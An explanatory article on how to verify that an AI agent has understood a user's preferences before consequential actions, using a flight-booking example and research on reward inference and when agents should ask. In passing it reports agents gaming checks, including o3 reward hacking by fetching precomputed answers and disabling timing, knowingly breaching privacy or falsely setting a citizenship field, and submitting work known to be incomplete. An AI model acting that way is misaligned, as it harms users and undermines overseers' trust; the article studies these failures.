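# Verifying whether an AI agent has understood a user's preferences before acting on them

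## What the agent has to understand, and what would show that it does

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code, moving files and paying for things. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The user is the person whose wishes the agent should carry out. Some of the agent's steps, such as looking up fares, are harmless. Others are consequential actions, which are hard or impossible to undo or affect other people. If the agent misreads the user when taking one of these, it can do damage before anyone notices. Verifying an agent's understanding means checking from outside the agent, before a consequential action, whether it has understood the user's wishes correctly.

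Suppose a user gives an agent access to an email account and a payment card, and types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon for the conference." The user also wants to arrive rested but does not mention it. The organisers have moved the conference to another date, and the user has not opened their email about it. The agent takes the old date from the calendar, finds the lowest fare, a night flight with a change of planes, and buys a non-refundable ticket. Although the ticket is cheap and goes to Lisbon, the user would never have agreed to it.

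### The wish, the facts and the action

A preference is what the user would choose between given outcomes, whether or not they have said so. This user would choose a somewhat more expensive daytime flight over a night of changing planes, so they have that preference even though they never stated it. The agent's interpretation, meaning its working account of what the user wants in this task, was "lowest fare, at any hour", so it misunderstood the preference. Even an agent that understood the preference perfectly would have bought a useless ticket for the wrong date if it had not found the organisers' email. An agent that had both the preference and the date right could still buy the night flight.

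These failures need different remedies. Asking the user about night flights would have corrected the agent's mistake about the user's wish. Asking about the date would have made things worse, because the user also thinks the old date is correct and would have confirmed it.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, ran an experiment that separates such failures. They gave 16 AI systems long chat histories containing 1,000 preferences of invented users, then tested each preference in two ways. One test asked for it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task to which it was relevant, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The researchers then took 722 cases in which one system, a memory add-on running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, had recalled the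 preference but not acted on it, and gave the model the missing information in steps. Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7% of the cases, so in those the system had failed to retrieve it. Stating the preference in plain words fixed another 53.0%, in which the model had the conversation but had not identified the preference in it. In the remaining 16.2%, the model still did not act on the preference after it was stated.

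GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and another language model did the grading, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The procedure carries over well, though. With the Lisbon agent, a tester can supply the new date and check the revised plan. If the plan still includes a night flight, the tester adds that the user wants to arrive rested. If the night flight is still there after that, the agent is failing to act on a preference it has been told.

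### Understanding is not obedience

That last possibility is common enough to treat separately. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of numerical code. o3's program fetched the answer that the scoring software had already computed, instead of computing it, and disabled the step that kept the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its shortcuts to be in line with what the user wanted, so a model that takes a shortcut may or may not have understood the user. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports more recent examples of models taking shortcuts despite understanding the task, with reasoning traces in which they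 acknowledge the rules of a game and dismiss the legitimate moves before breaking those rules.

Agents that operate a computer for someone can also recognize a problem with an action and take it anyway. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-4.1 noted in its reasoning that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would breach privacy, and then uploaded them. Another, running on Claude Opus 4, noted that the user was not a US citizen but turned on the "U.S. Citizen" setting because the user had asked for the lowest tax.

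The gap also appears with ordinary preferences about how an assistant should behave. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) gave a personal agent the user's correct setting outright. For one group of settings, the agent's behaviour matched the correct setting in only 60% of the cases where it had identified that setting, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. The paper attributes this to interaction habits that the stated preference did not override. *TellOnce* (2026) calls the disconnect the access–compliance gap and draws on 142 records from real coding sessions in which an agent violated a correction the user had made.

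A check of understanding therefore doesn't test whether the agent will do what the user wants. An agent may describe the Lisbon wish correctly and still buy the night flight, so a bad purchase does not by itself prove that the agent misunderstood the user. Passing the check is still valuable, because an agent that misunderstands the wish can satisfy the user only by luck.

### A definition that a tester can use

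"Understanding" needs a testable definition. A workable one is that an agent understands a user's preferences for a task if faithfully following its interpretation leads to actions the user would accept across the situations the task may produce.

One good booking is little evidence that the agent has understood the user, because it covers only one situation. In other situations, the daytime flight may cost €20 more than the night flight, or €300 more. The chosen fare may sell out at the payment page. The conference may move by a week, or move online, in which case the only acceptable action is to buy nothing. A tester can draw up a range of such situations, work out which action follows from the agent's interpretation in each, and count the share of those actions the user would accept. Even a 95% share can be misleading, because the other 5% may contain every case in which the agent wastes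 the fare.

"Would accept" refers to a user who knows the relevant facts. A user who clicks "approve" on a ticket for the old date has accepted it in one sense, but will reject it after opening the organisers' email. "Faithfully carried out" separates understanding from obedience, so o3's cheating does not count as a misunderstanding if its account of the user's intention was right. The definition also covers only the task, so the agent can understand the Lisbon booking without knowing the user's taste in music.

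Research on language usually judges understanding by behaviour. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that the field has mostly studied understanding through performance on tasks that people believe require it. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. They want user and agent to reach "common ground", meaning operational alignment about the task, and state that they are not suggesting agents understand as people do.

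A stricter view holds that understanding requires the right internal grasp, whatever the behaviour looks like. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic defence of this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, and one could still lack intelligence because of how it processes information. His example is a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous stored table of inputs and outputs. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence for this in its linguistic behaviour, so the example does not refute the behavioural view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field deeply divided on whether language models understand what they read and write.

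Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of internal organisation that someone who holds the strict view could look for. At the lowest, the model has a concept, which is one internal state that ties together many descriptions of the same thing. Next, it connects concepts into facts about the world and keeps them up to date. At the highest, it has a compact principle from which many facts follow, where before it had only memorised them. Their leading example of a concept is a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation to the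 bridge and eventually claimed to be the bridge. This intervention is the strongest evidence because it shows that the pattern affects what the model does.

For the Lisbon agent, the equivalent evidence would be an internal state that tracks this user's wish to arrive rested, however the user words it, and that changes which flight the agent chooses when a researcher alters it. A user buying a ticket cannot look for such a state, and a company that rents its model from another firm may not be able to either. The evidence would also be incomplete. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in one model, so the agent may represent the wish accurately but not use that representation when it books this flight.

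To apply the working definition, a tester needs varied situations and some way of knowing what the user would accept. Applying the strict view requires access to the model's internals and a theory of what to look for there. The working definition is the better standard for a flight booking, because if Block's table really did produce an acceptable booking in every possible situation, the user would lose nothing by relying on it. But no tester can try every situation, and several different preferences can fit the same observed behaviour, so evidence from inside the model is useful for assessing the situations nobody tried.

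### What a request leaves out

A user's request can leave out preferences that change which option is best. A reward function represents preferences formally by giving each state or outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose the night flight costs €90, the daytime flight costs €140, and the user would pay up to €80 to arrive rested. A reward function based on the literal request counts only the fare, so it gives the night flight −90 and the daytime flight −140, which makes the night flight better. One based on the user's actual preferences subtracts a further 80 for arriving exhausted, which puts the night flight at −170 and makes the daytime flight better. "Never book a night flight" would also be a wrong interpretation, because the night flight would be better again if the daytime fare rose to €200.

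*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the prompt as a projection of the user's intent that loses information. The full intent includes the options the user has already ruled out and why. Because the agent optimises for the prompt, it can satisfy the prompt to the letter and still violate the intent.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sorted missing information into four kinds. They reviewed 33 office tasks in a simulated software company and noted which sorts of information, when absent, made agents fail or take different approaches. They later removed such information deliberately to see whether agents would ask for it.

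| Kind | What is missing | In the Lisbon booking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The thing to produce, or what counts as finished | Does "book me a flight" include the return? |
| Constraint | A rule, limit or threshold | How much more may a daytime flight cost? |
| Input | The data source, file, system or tool to use | Which record of the date is current, the calendar entry or the organisers' email? |
| Context | Background needed to read the request correctly | Which conference, if the user has two coming up? |

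A request is underspecified when, with the available context, it leaves open which action the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that the same words may be underspecified for one agent and clear to another that has read the mailbox. The paper sorts the resulting errors by where they surface. An agent may call the wrong tool, as when a user says "request $30" and the agent sends $30. It may call the right tool with a wrong or unsupported value. Or it may settle on one of several possible readings without justification, as the Lisbon agent did when it chose a night flight. The old date is harder to detect because it comes from the calendar, so nothing in the agent's context looks wrong until someone opens the email.

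Anthropic also distinguishes gaps the agent can close by its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, the agent can look up the current date of the conference, but it needs the user to say how much a night's sleep is worth to them.

### Supplying information and verifying that it arrived

Suppose the agent asks about night flights and the user answers, "I'd rather not." The agent may still ignore this answer in its search, or treat it as a flat ban that adds €300 to the fare. Bansal and colleagues argue that stating goals and preferences is not enough if the agent then misunderstands or ignores them, so users also need a way to verify what the agent took from their words. Questions and interviews give the agent information, but restatements, tests and inspection are what show whether it has taken that information in. A developer who has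 improved only the questions and interviews has no evidence yet about whether the agent takes in the answers.

For a task like the Lisbon booking, the work falls into this order:

1. Decide which actions need a check. Comparing fares does not; paying for one does.
2. Ask clarifying questions, which are questions the agent puts to the user to fill a gap in the request.
3. Elicit preferences that the user has not stated or not yet formed, through comparisons, ratings, examples or interviews.
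4. Review what the agent's memory holds about the user, including anything out of date.
5. Have the agent restate in its own words what it takes the task to be and what it will do, and ask for the user's approval, meaning consent to that specific action or plan.
6. Test the agent on cases whose right answers the tester already knows.
7. Check the facts on which the action depends, starting here with the date of the conference.
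8. Inspect the agent's written reasoning and, where someone has access, the model's internal picture of the user.
9. Combine the results into a decision to go ahead, ask again or stop.

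## Why correct behaviour does not prove understanding

Suppose the Lisbon agent finds a direct daytime flight for €85 and a night flight for €90, and books the daytime one, as the user wanted. An agent that considers only the fare would have made the same booking, as would one that considers only whether the user arrives rested, and one that weighs fare and rest as the user does. Their choices differ when prices change. If the daytime flight costs €140 next time and the night flight still costs €90, the fare-only agent books the night flight. If the daytime flight costs €900, the rest-only agent still books it.

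Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from choices. Researchers developed it mainly for machines that watch people, for example to learn what a driver wants from how they drive. A tester who watches an agent book flights faces the same mathematical problem, except that a person is now watching a machine. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

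### The set of preferences that fit

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) calls this set the consistent reward set. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and the set contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the Lisbon booking, let *m* be the weight the agent puts on each euro saved and *r* the weight it puts on arriving rested. A daytime flight scores *r* − *m* × fare, and a night flight scores −*m* × fare.

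A pair of weights belongs to the set if the chosen flight scores at least as high as the one the agent passed over. For the first booking this means *r* − 85*m* ≥ −90*m*, or *r* ≥ −5*m*. The general condition has the same shape:

**w** · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0

Here **w** is the list of weights, *s* is a situation, *a* is the action the policy takes there and *b* is any other action. Φ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total of each feature if the agent takes *a* and then follows its policy, with later amounts counting for less. For a single booking, Φ is the fare and the rest that come with the flight. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. The consistent reward set contains the weights that satisfy every inequality.

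Three bookings show the cuts at work. The last column assumes that the agent prefers a lower fare or is indifferent to it.

| Fares | Agent books | Condition | What the booking rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day €85, night €90 | Day | *r* ≥ −5*m* | An agent that would pay more than €5 to arrive tired |
| Day €140, night €90 | Day | *r* ≥ 50*m* | An agent that looks only at the fare |
| Day €200, night €90 | Night | *r* ≤ 110*m* | An agent that looks only at rest |

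After the third booking, the tester knows that the agent values a rested arrival at between €50 and €110. The user values it at €80, so the agent may be right. Doubling both weights would not change any booking, so this ambiguity is harmless.

A reward function with both weights set to zero is also consistent with the agent's bookings. It scores every flight zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds whatever the agent books. No observation can rule this function out, because an agent with no preference between flights might have picked these three by chance. Brown and colleagues therefore point out that a reward must belong to the consistent set for the agent to be aligned, but that belonging to it is not sufficient. An agent that optimises the all-zero reward may do anything on the next booking. Rewards at the edges of the set cause a milder problem. If the agent values rest at exactly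 €50, it is indifferent when the daytime flight costs €50 more, and it may buy the night flight. To exclude such cases, the researchers define a narrower set of rewards, for which every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the user. They build alignment tests from comparisons chosen to check whether the agent's reward belongs to this narrower set.

### When the agent also makes mistakes

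So far the agent has always picked the best flight by its own weights, but it can also make mistakes. Suppose it books a night flight after the user has asked to arrive rested. The agent could have made the same booking because it gives rest no weight, or because it weighs rest exactly as the user does but misread a 3 a.m. departure as 3 p.m.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward function can explain any policy. They split whatever produces behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy and wants to recover both parts. Any reward function fits that policy when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. This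 holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour would not resolve the ambiguity.

A wrong guess about a user's preferences can have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Whatever policy a helper follows without knowing the user's preferences, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. The theorem concerns human behaviour, so it also applies to an agent that studies the user's past bookings. Three night flights last year may mean that the user likes low fares, or that the user booked late each time and later wished they hadn't.

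Most of these explanations are absurd, and a preference for simple explanations would normally get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here it does not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and consider three absurd explanations of an agent's bookings:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner is a fixed list of what to do.
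- The agent wanted precisely the actions it took, and plans perfectly.
- The agent disliked precisely the actions it took, and always picks what it likes least.

Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain roughly as much information as the policy. Each absurd explanation needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation has to be longer if it includes how strongly each bias operates and where. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, and it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences and errors would have to include that difference and thousands like it.

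The argument relies on the conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, which is supported by evidence from human psychology and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The conjecture is less secure for a software agent, whose errors might have a short description. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew the true explanation.

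Another of their results does not need the conjecture. Reversing every preference in the sensible explanation, and also reversing the planner so that it seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, leaves the behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel. The program becomes barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell an agent that competently seeks rest for the user from one that seeks exhaustion and always fails.

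### How far the replies go

People who watch a travel agent book sensible flights don't seriously wonder whether the agent is trying to exhaust its clients, so something must limit how ambiguous the agent's behaviour is in practice.

More varied situations reduce the ambiguity, provided that the agent does not err. The three bookings narrowed the value of rest to a €60 range, and further bookings at other prices would narrow it more. Citing earlier work by Amin and Singh, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer who sees optimal behaviour in a rich enough class of environments can resolve the ambiguity, apart from harmless rescaling. Variety is not enough for agents that may err, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

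An observer can instead make an assumption about the agent's errors. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it picks better options more often. Suppose the daytime flight is worth three units more to the agent than the night flight. The agent would then book the night flight about 5% of the time, and would do so five times in a row about once in four million. Now suppose the agent has a systematic fault, such as always taking the first result on a page sorted by fare, and books five night flights in a row. A tester who assumes noisy rationality would conclude with great confidence that the agent puts little weight on rest. A developer who knows about the fault would attribute the bookings to the sorting.

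Assumptions of this kind support the inference only if they are right, and we can't tell from the bookings that they are. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and note that people rely on them constantly. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Those assumptions may not hold for a language model.

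A tester rarely needs the whole reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method that learns a task from an expert's demonstrations and performs close to the expert's level, even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. Similarly, if today's daytime flight costs €20 more than the night flight, the Lisbon agent will buy the daytime flight at any value of rest between €50 and €110, so the exact value makes no difference. If the daytime flight costs €70 more, an agent that values rest at €60 will buy the night flight, while one that values it at €80 will buy the daytime flight. A check is therefore worth making when the remaining explanations lead to different actions.

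This reply is sound, but the "surviving explanations" include only those the tester thought of. The weights above cover only fare and rest. If all three earlier tickets were refundable, the bookings don't show how the agent treats a non-refundable one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, contrasts preferences with physics. A physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but two accounts of a user's preferences may predict the user's past behaviour equally well and still lead an agent that acts on them to make opposite purchases.

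### Goals that match only in training

Experiments with trained agents show that the ambiguity does cause failures. In the video game CoinRun, a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so training had not favoured the intended goal. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random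 in a small share of the training levels. This fits the explanation, since the two goals called for different actions in those levels.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced a similar failure in DeepMind's language model Gopher. Their prompt contained worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters in a sum before evaluating it. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model often asked a needless question first ("What's 6?"). The examples were consistent both with asking only when a value is missing and with always asking something before answering. A tester who had seen only sums with missing values would have concluded that Gopher knew when to ask.

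Both systems are primitive by current standards, and neither experiment shows how often current agents will fail in this way. Newer agents do still pursue wrong goals competently, though the cause may be different. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask for help and classified their failures. The GPT models and Gemini most often failed by breaking the task down around the wrong goal from the start. This pattern accounted for 71–73% of GPT 5.4's failures, and the model carried out its mistaken plan with high confidence. These wrong goals may come from misreading a particular task rather than from training. In either case, a user who sees the agent making orderly, confident progress cannot tell from this whether it is heading for the right result.

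### Models that define a concept and cannot use it

A tester might hope to do better by asking questions, as examiners do with students. A student who can define a haiku and answer a few well-chosen questions about it almost certainly understands haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this method works for people and whether it works for language models.

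*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that a short exam can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no human misinterpretation gets entirely right, so any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation. This guarantee fails if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, because a model could then answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that supposedly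 consisted only of façades.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept, as the keystone test of understanding. They then had to decide whether given examples fitted the concept, produce examples under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Experts, the researchers and automatic checkers supplied or checked the answers, giving 3,159 labelled data points in total.

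The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. In classification, they misjudged about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1. The lowest failure rate on generation was 23%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but when asked to complete such a poem, it supplies a word that does not rhyme. It then recognises that the word does not rhyme.

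That last step suggests that the model did not just hold a wrong definition. In a test of this, models produced an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judged in a fresh query whether it was one. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself often, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.03 and almost never did. That consistency does not settle whether o3-mini understood the concepts, because it did worse than GPT-4o in a further test. Models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The misgrading rate, which the paper doubles, was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.46 for GPT-4o.

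A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study never gave its tasks to people. The lack of human testing is the study's main weakness, since its argument depends on a contrast with humans that it asserts without measuring. The critic also thinks that doubling the failure rates makes the problem look bigger than it is. This is fair for classification, but the critic also halves the generation and editing rates, which the study had not doubled. Even with the halved figures, the critic doubts that people would fail so often and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The paper answers a related objection, that one definition is too short a test. When the study simulated longer tests by adding correctly classified examples to the definition,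 the models' success on further questions improved only modestly.

Separate evidence suggests that models organise concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of experience, such as bodily or social experience, to which people and 21 models tie abstract concepts. The models' answers matched people's far less than people's answers matched one another's, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. This undercuts the assumption that a model which passes a human exam has done so in the way a person would, though it is not direct evidence about errors on a flight booking. The models' answers did resemble each other, which is a reason to be careful about having one model judge whether another has understood, because the two may share a misreading.

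### What newer models do

All seven models in the main Potemkin experiment are now old, so its rates may not apply to current agents. Related tests from 2026 suggest that the gap between stating a concept and applying it persists, though its size varies widely by task.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) is the closest to the user's situation. It tested whether models that recognise what a person believes or wants can also use that knowledge. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time and applied them correctly 27.5% of the time. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better on part of the application test than on the recognition test. Testers therefore cannot assume the same gap from one task to the next. Putting examples in the prompt raised a Qwen model's accuracy on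 one set of harder questions from 38.0% to 66.5%, so developers can repair at least part of the failure.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials. In the other two, it stated the rules of an unfamiliar world correctly but dropped or distorted one when rewriting them in a form it could work with. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed fewer trials, but mostly failed at other stages. Five trials per model are too few to estimate reliable rates.

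*STOCKTAKE* (2026) shows how counts of such gaps can mislead. Four models managed a simulated stock of goods and detected 84–88% of the hidden disruptions to it. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the disrupted weeks it had diagnosed correctly, but in only 19% of those it had not. The obvious disruptions were probably also the severe ones, and some may have caused a shortage whatever the model did, so the 34% may overstate how often it failed to act on what it knew. A tester who finds that an agent described a flight preference correctly and then violated it should likewise check whether any acceptable flight was on sale.

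### Asking the agent whether it understood

Asking the agent whether it has understood does not settle the question, because its answer is more behaviour with the same range of possible explanations as the booking. Suppose the user types, "Do you understand that I want to arrive rested?", and the agent says yes. An agent that weighs rest as the user does would say this, but so would one that repeats whatever the user has just stressed, or one that can define "rested" perfectly and will still choose the 3 a.m. departure. To treat the answer as a report of what the agent will act on, the user has to assume that its statements and actions come from the same interpretation. That assumption is usually safe with a person, but with a language model it is one of the things in doubt.

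An agent's statements are still useful. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) had a model write a plan before each run of a simulated laboratory experiment, and compared the plan with what followed. The model earned 87% of the available score on decisions that the plan set out in full and 62% on those the plan did not mention. A full plan was therefore a good sign, but the model also got much right that it had never written down. When it lost points on a decision it had fully planned, it had usually carried out the plan and then made mistakes in interpreting its results or writing the report. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by contrast, Claude often recognised that it could not complete a task and submitted its work anyway.

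How much an answer reveals depends on the question. Every version of the Lisbon agent can say yes to "Do you understand?", so a tester learns more by asking "Which flight would you book if the daytime one cost €70 more?" If agents answer as they would act, one that values rest at €60 will give a different answer from one that values it at €80. The tester can then set up that choice and check whether the agent's booking matches its answer.

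## Deciding which actions need a check first

Every check takes at least a moment of the user's attention. Asking before each step of the Lisbon booking would leave the user doing most of the work, but an agent that never asked would eventually waste money on a fare. Someone, usually the developer, has to decide which actions the agent may take without checking.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent is about to buy the non-refundable night flight. The chance that it has misread the user is 30%, and a misreading would cost the user €200 in a wasted ticket and a more expensive replacement. Answering a question would take about €5 worth of the user's attention. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × €200 = €60. If it asks and the answer makes the user's preference clear, the only loss is that €5 worth of attention, so the agent should ask.

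Let *p* be the chance of a misreading, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of the check. Acting blind costs *pL* on average, so the agent should check when

*pL* > *c*

The €60 that the answer saves on average is its value of information, meaning how much the expected outcome improves if the agent gets the answer before acting. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the break-even chance of a misreading, *c*/*L*, which here is 5/200, or 2.5%. The agent should ask whenever it estimates a higher chance than that.

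If the ticket has free cancellation, a misreading costs only the €10 worth of trouble it takes to cancel and rebook. Booking without asking then costs €3 on average, less than the €5 cost of asking, so the agent should book. The break-even chance of a misreading has risen to 5/10, or 50%.

The agent's doubt is 30% in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80%" would get one of them wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed confidence thresholds for this reason in *Value of Information*. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. In four domains, including flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when answering took a lot of effort. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

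The rule assumes that the answer will reveal any mistake. If a question would expose only half of the possible misreadings, it saves an average of €30 per misreading instead of €60, and the break-even chance doubles to 5%. Asking the user about the conference date would save nothing, since the user has it wrong too. Opening the organisers' email takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing at nearly any level of doubt.

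To check whether an agent follows such a rule, testers need to know how much each answer improves the agent's decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this with planning problems that a solver can work out exactly. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator holds the missing facts. For each missing fact, the solver computes how much worse the decision is without it, so testers don't have to rely on their own judgment to decide whether a question was worth asking.

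### Letting the user correct the action afterwards

An agent can also find out what a user wants by taking an action the user can reverse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in its calculation by comparing asking before acting with acting first and trying again after the user's correction. If the agent books a refundable night flight and the user replies "not overnight, please", the agent has learned what it would have learned by asking.

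The loss is only €10, however, if the user notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline. A user who misses the deadline loses the full €200. With a 30% chance of misreading, booking first is better than asking only if the average loss from a misreading is below about €17, which requires the user to catch the mistake in time in more than 96% of cases. This user has already left the organisers' email unread, so the agent should probably ask even though cancellation is free.

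### Grading actions in advance

Nobody can estimate *p* and *L* for every click, but a developer can sort an agent's tools in advance. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes: lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check whether something is valid; and commit tools, which change something. Of the 541 tools in its simulated environments, 176 were commit tools, so an agent that had to check only before using those could use the other two-thirds or so without a check.

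The "commit" category still includes both a free 24-hour hold on a fare and a non-refundable purchase. A useful grading also has to separate actions by how easily the user can reverse them, how much harm a mistake would do, and who would be harmed.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who bears it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for fares | Nothing to undo | None | Nobody | None |
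| Hold a fare for free | It lapses by itself | A moment's attention | User | None, but tell the user |
| Buy a refundable ticket | Until the deadline | €10, or €200 if the user misses the deadline | User | Ask if the user may miss it |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | No | €200 | User | Always |
| Email the organisers to confirm attendance | No, though a correction can follow | Confusion, or a wasted place | Organisers | Always |

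The action in the last row would go ahead without a check if the developer counted only the money the user could lose. The organisers never agreed to bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes, and the user may not hear about the problem for weeks.

Grading actions one at a time can also miss a loss caused by their order. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight. The cancellation looked safe by itself because the user had requested it. The check belongs before the first irreversible step, and here it would have been enough to search for the seat before cancelling.

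### When nobody can trust the probability

A developer can use the break-even chance without a good estimate of *p*, because they need to know only whether *p* is above or below it. For the non-refundable ticket, the agent could skip the check only if it misread fewer than one such request in 40. Few developers have evidence for that, so the agent should always check. If the loss is smaller than the cost of the check, the break-even chance exceeds 100%, so checking is never worthwhile. A precise estimate matters only for actions in between, such as the refundable ticket.

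A developer can also replace the probability with a list of conditions. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when it detects a gap in specification, verification or authority. The agent must then ask, verify or hand the task over. In the Lisbon booking, there is a specification gap because the user has not said how much more a daytime flight may cost, and a verification gap because the agent has not confirmed the date. A fare above the spending limit the user set would be an authority gap.

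When the agent is uncertain about the user's goal, it can also do less. A Microsoft guideline advises designers to have the system clarify the goal or gracefully reduce its service in that case. The Lisbon agent could put two itineraries in the basket and leave the payment to the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gave an early account of combining automation with direct user control in this way, using a meeting-scheduling system as its example.

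### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to estimate the chance of a misreading is to have the model state its confidence. A developer can also sample several interpretations of the request and see how often they disagree. If seven of ten are "lowest fare at any hour" and three are "lowest fare at a reasonable hour", this suggests about a 30% chance that the more common interpretation is wrong. Other options are to use the probabilities the model assigns to its next words or to train a separate predictor on labelled examples.

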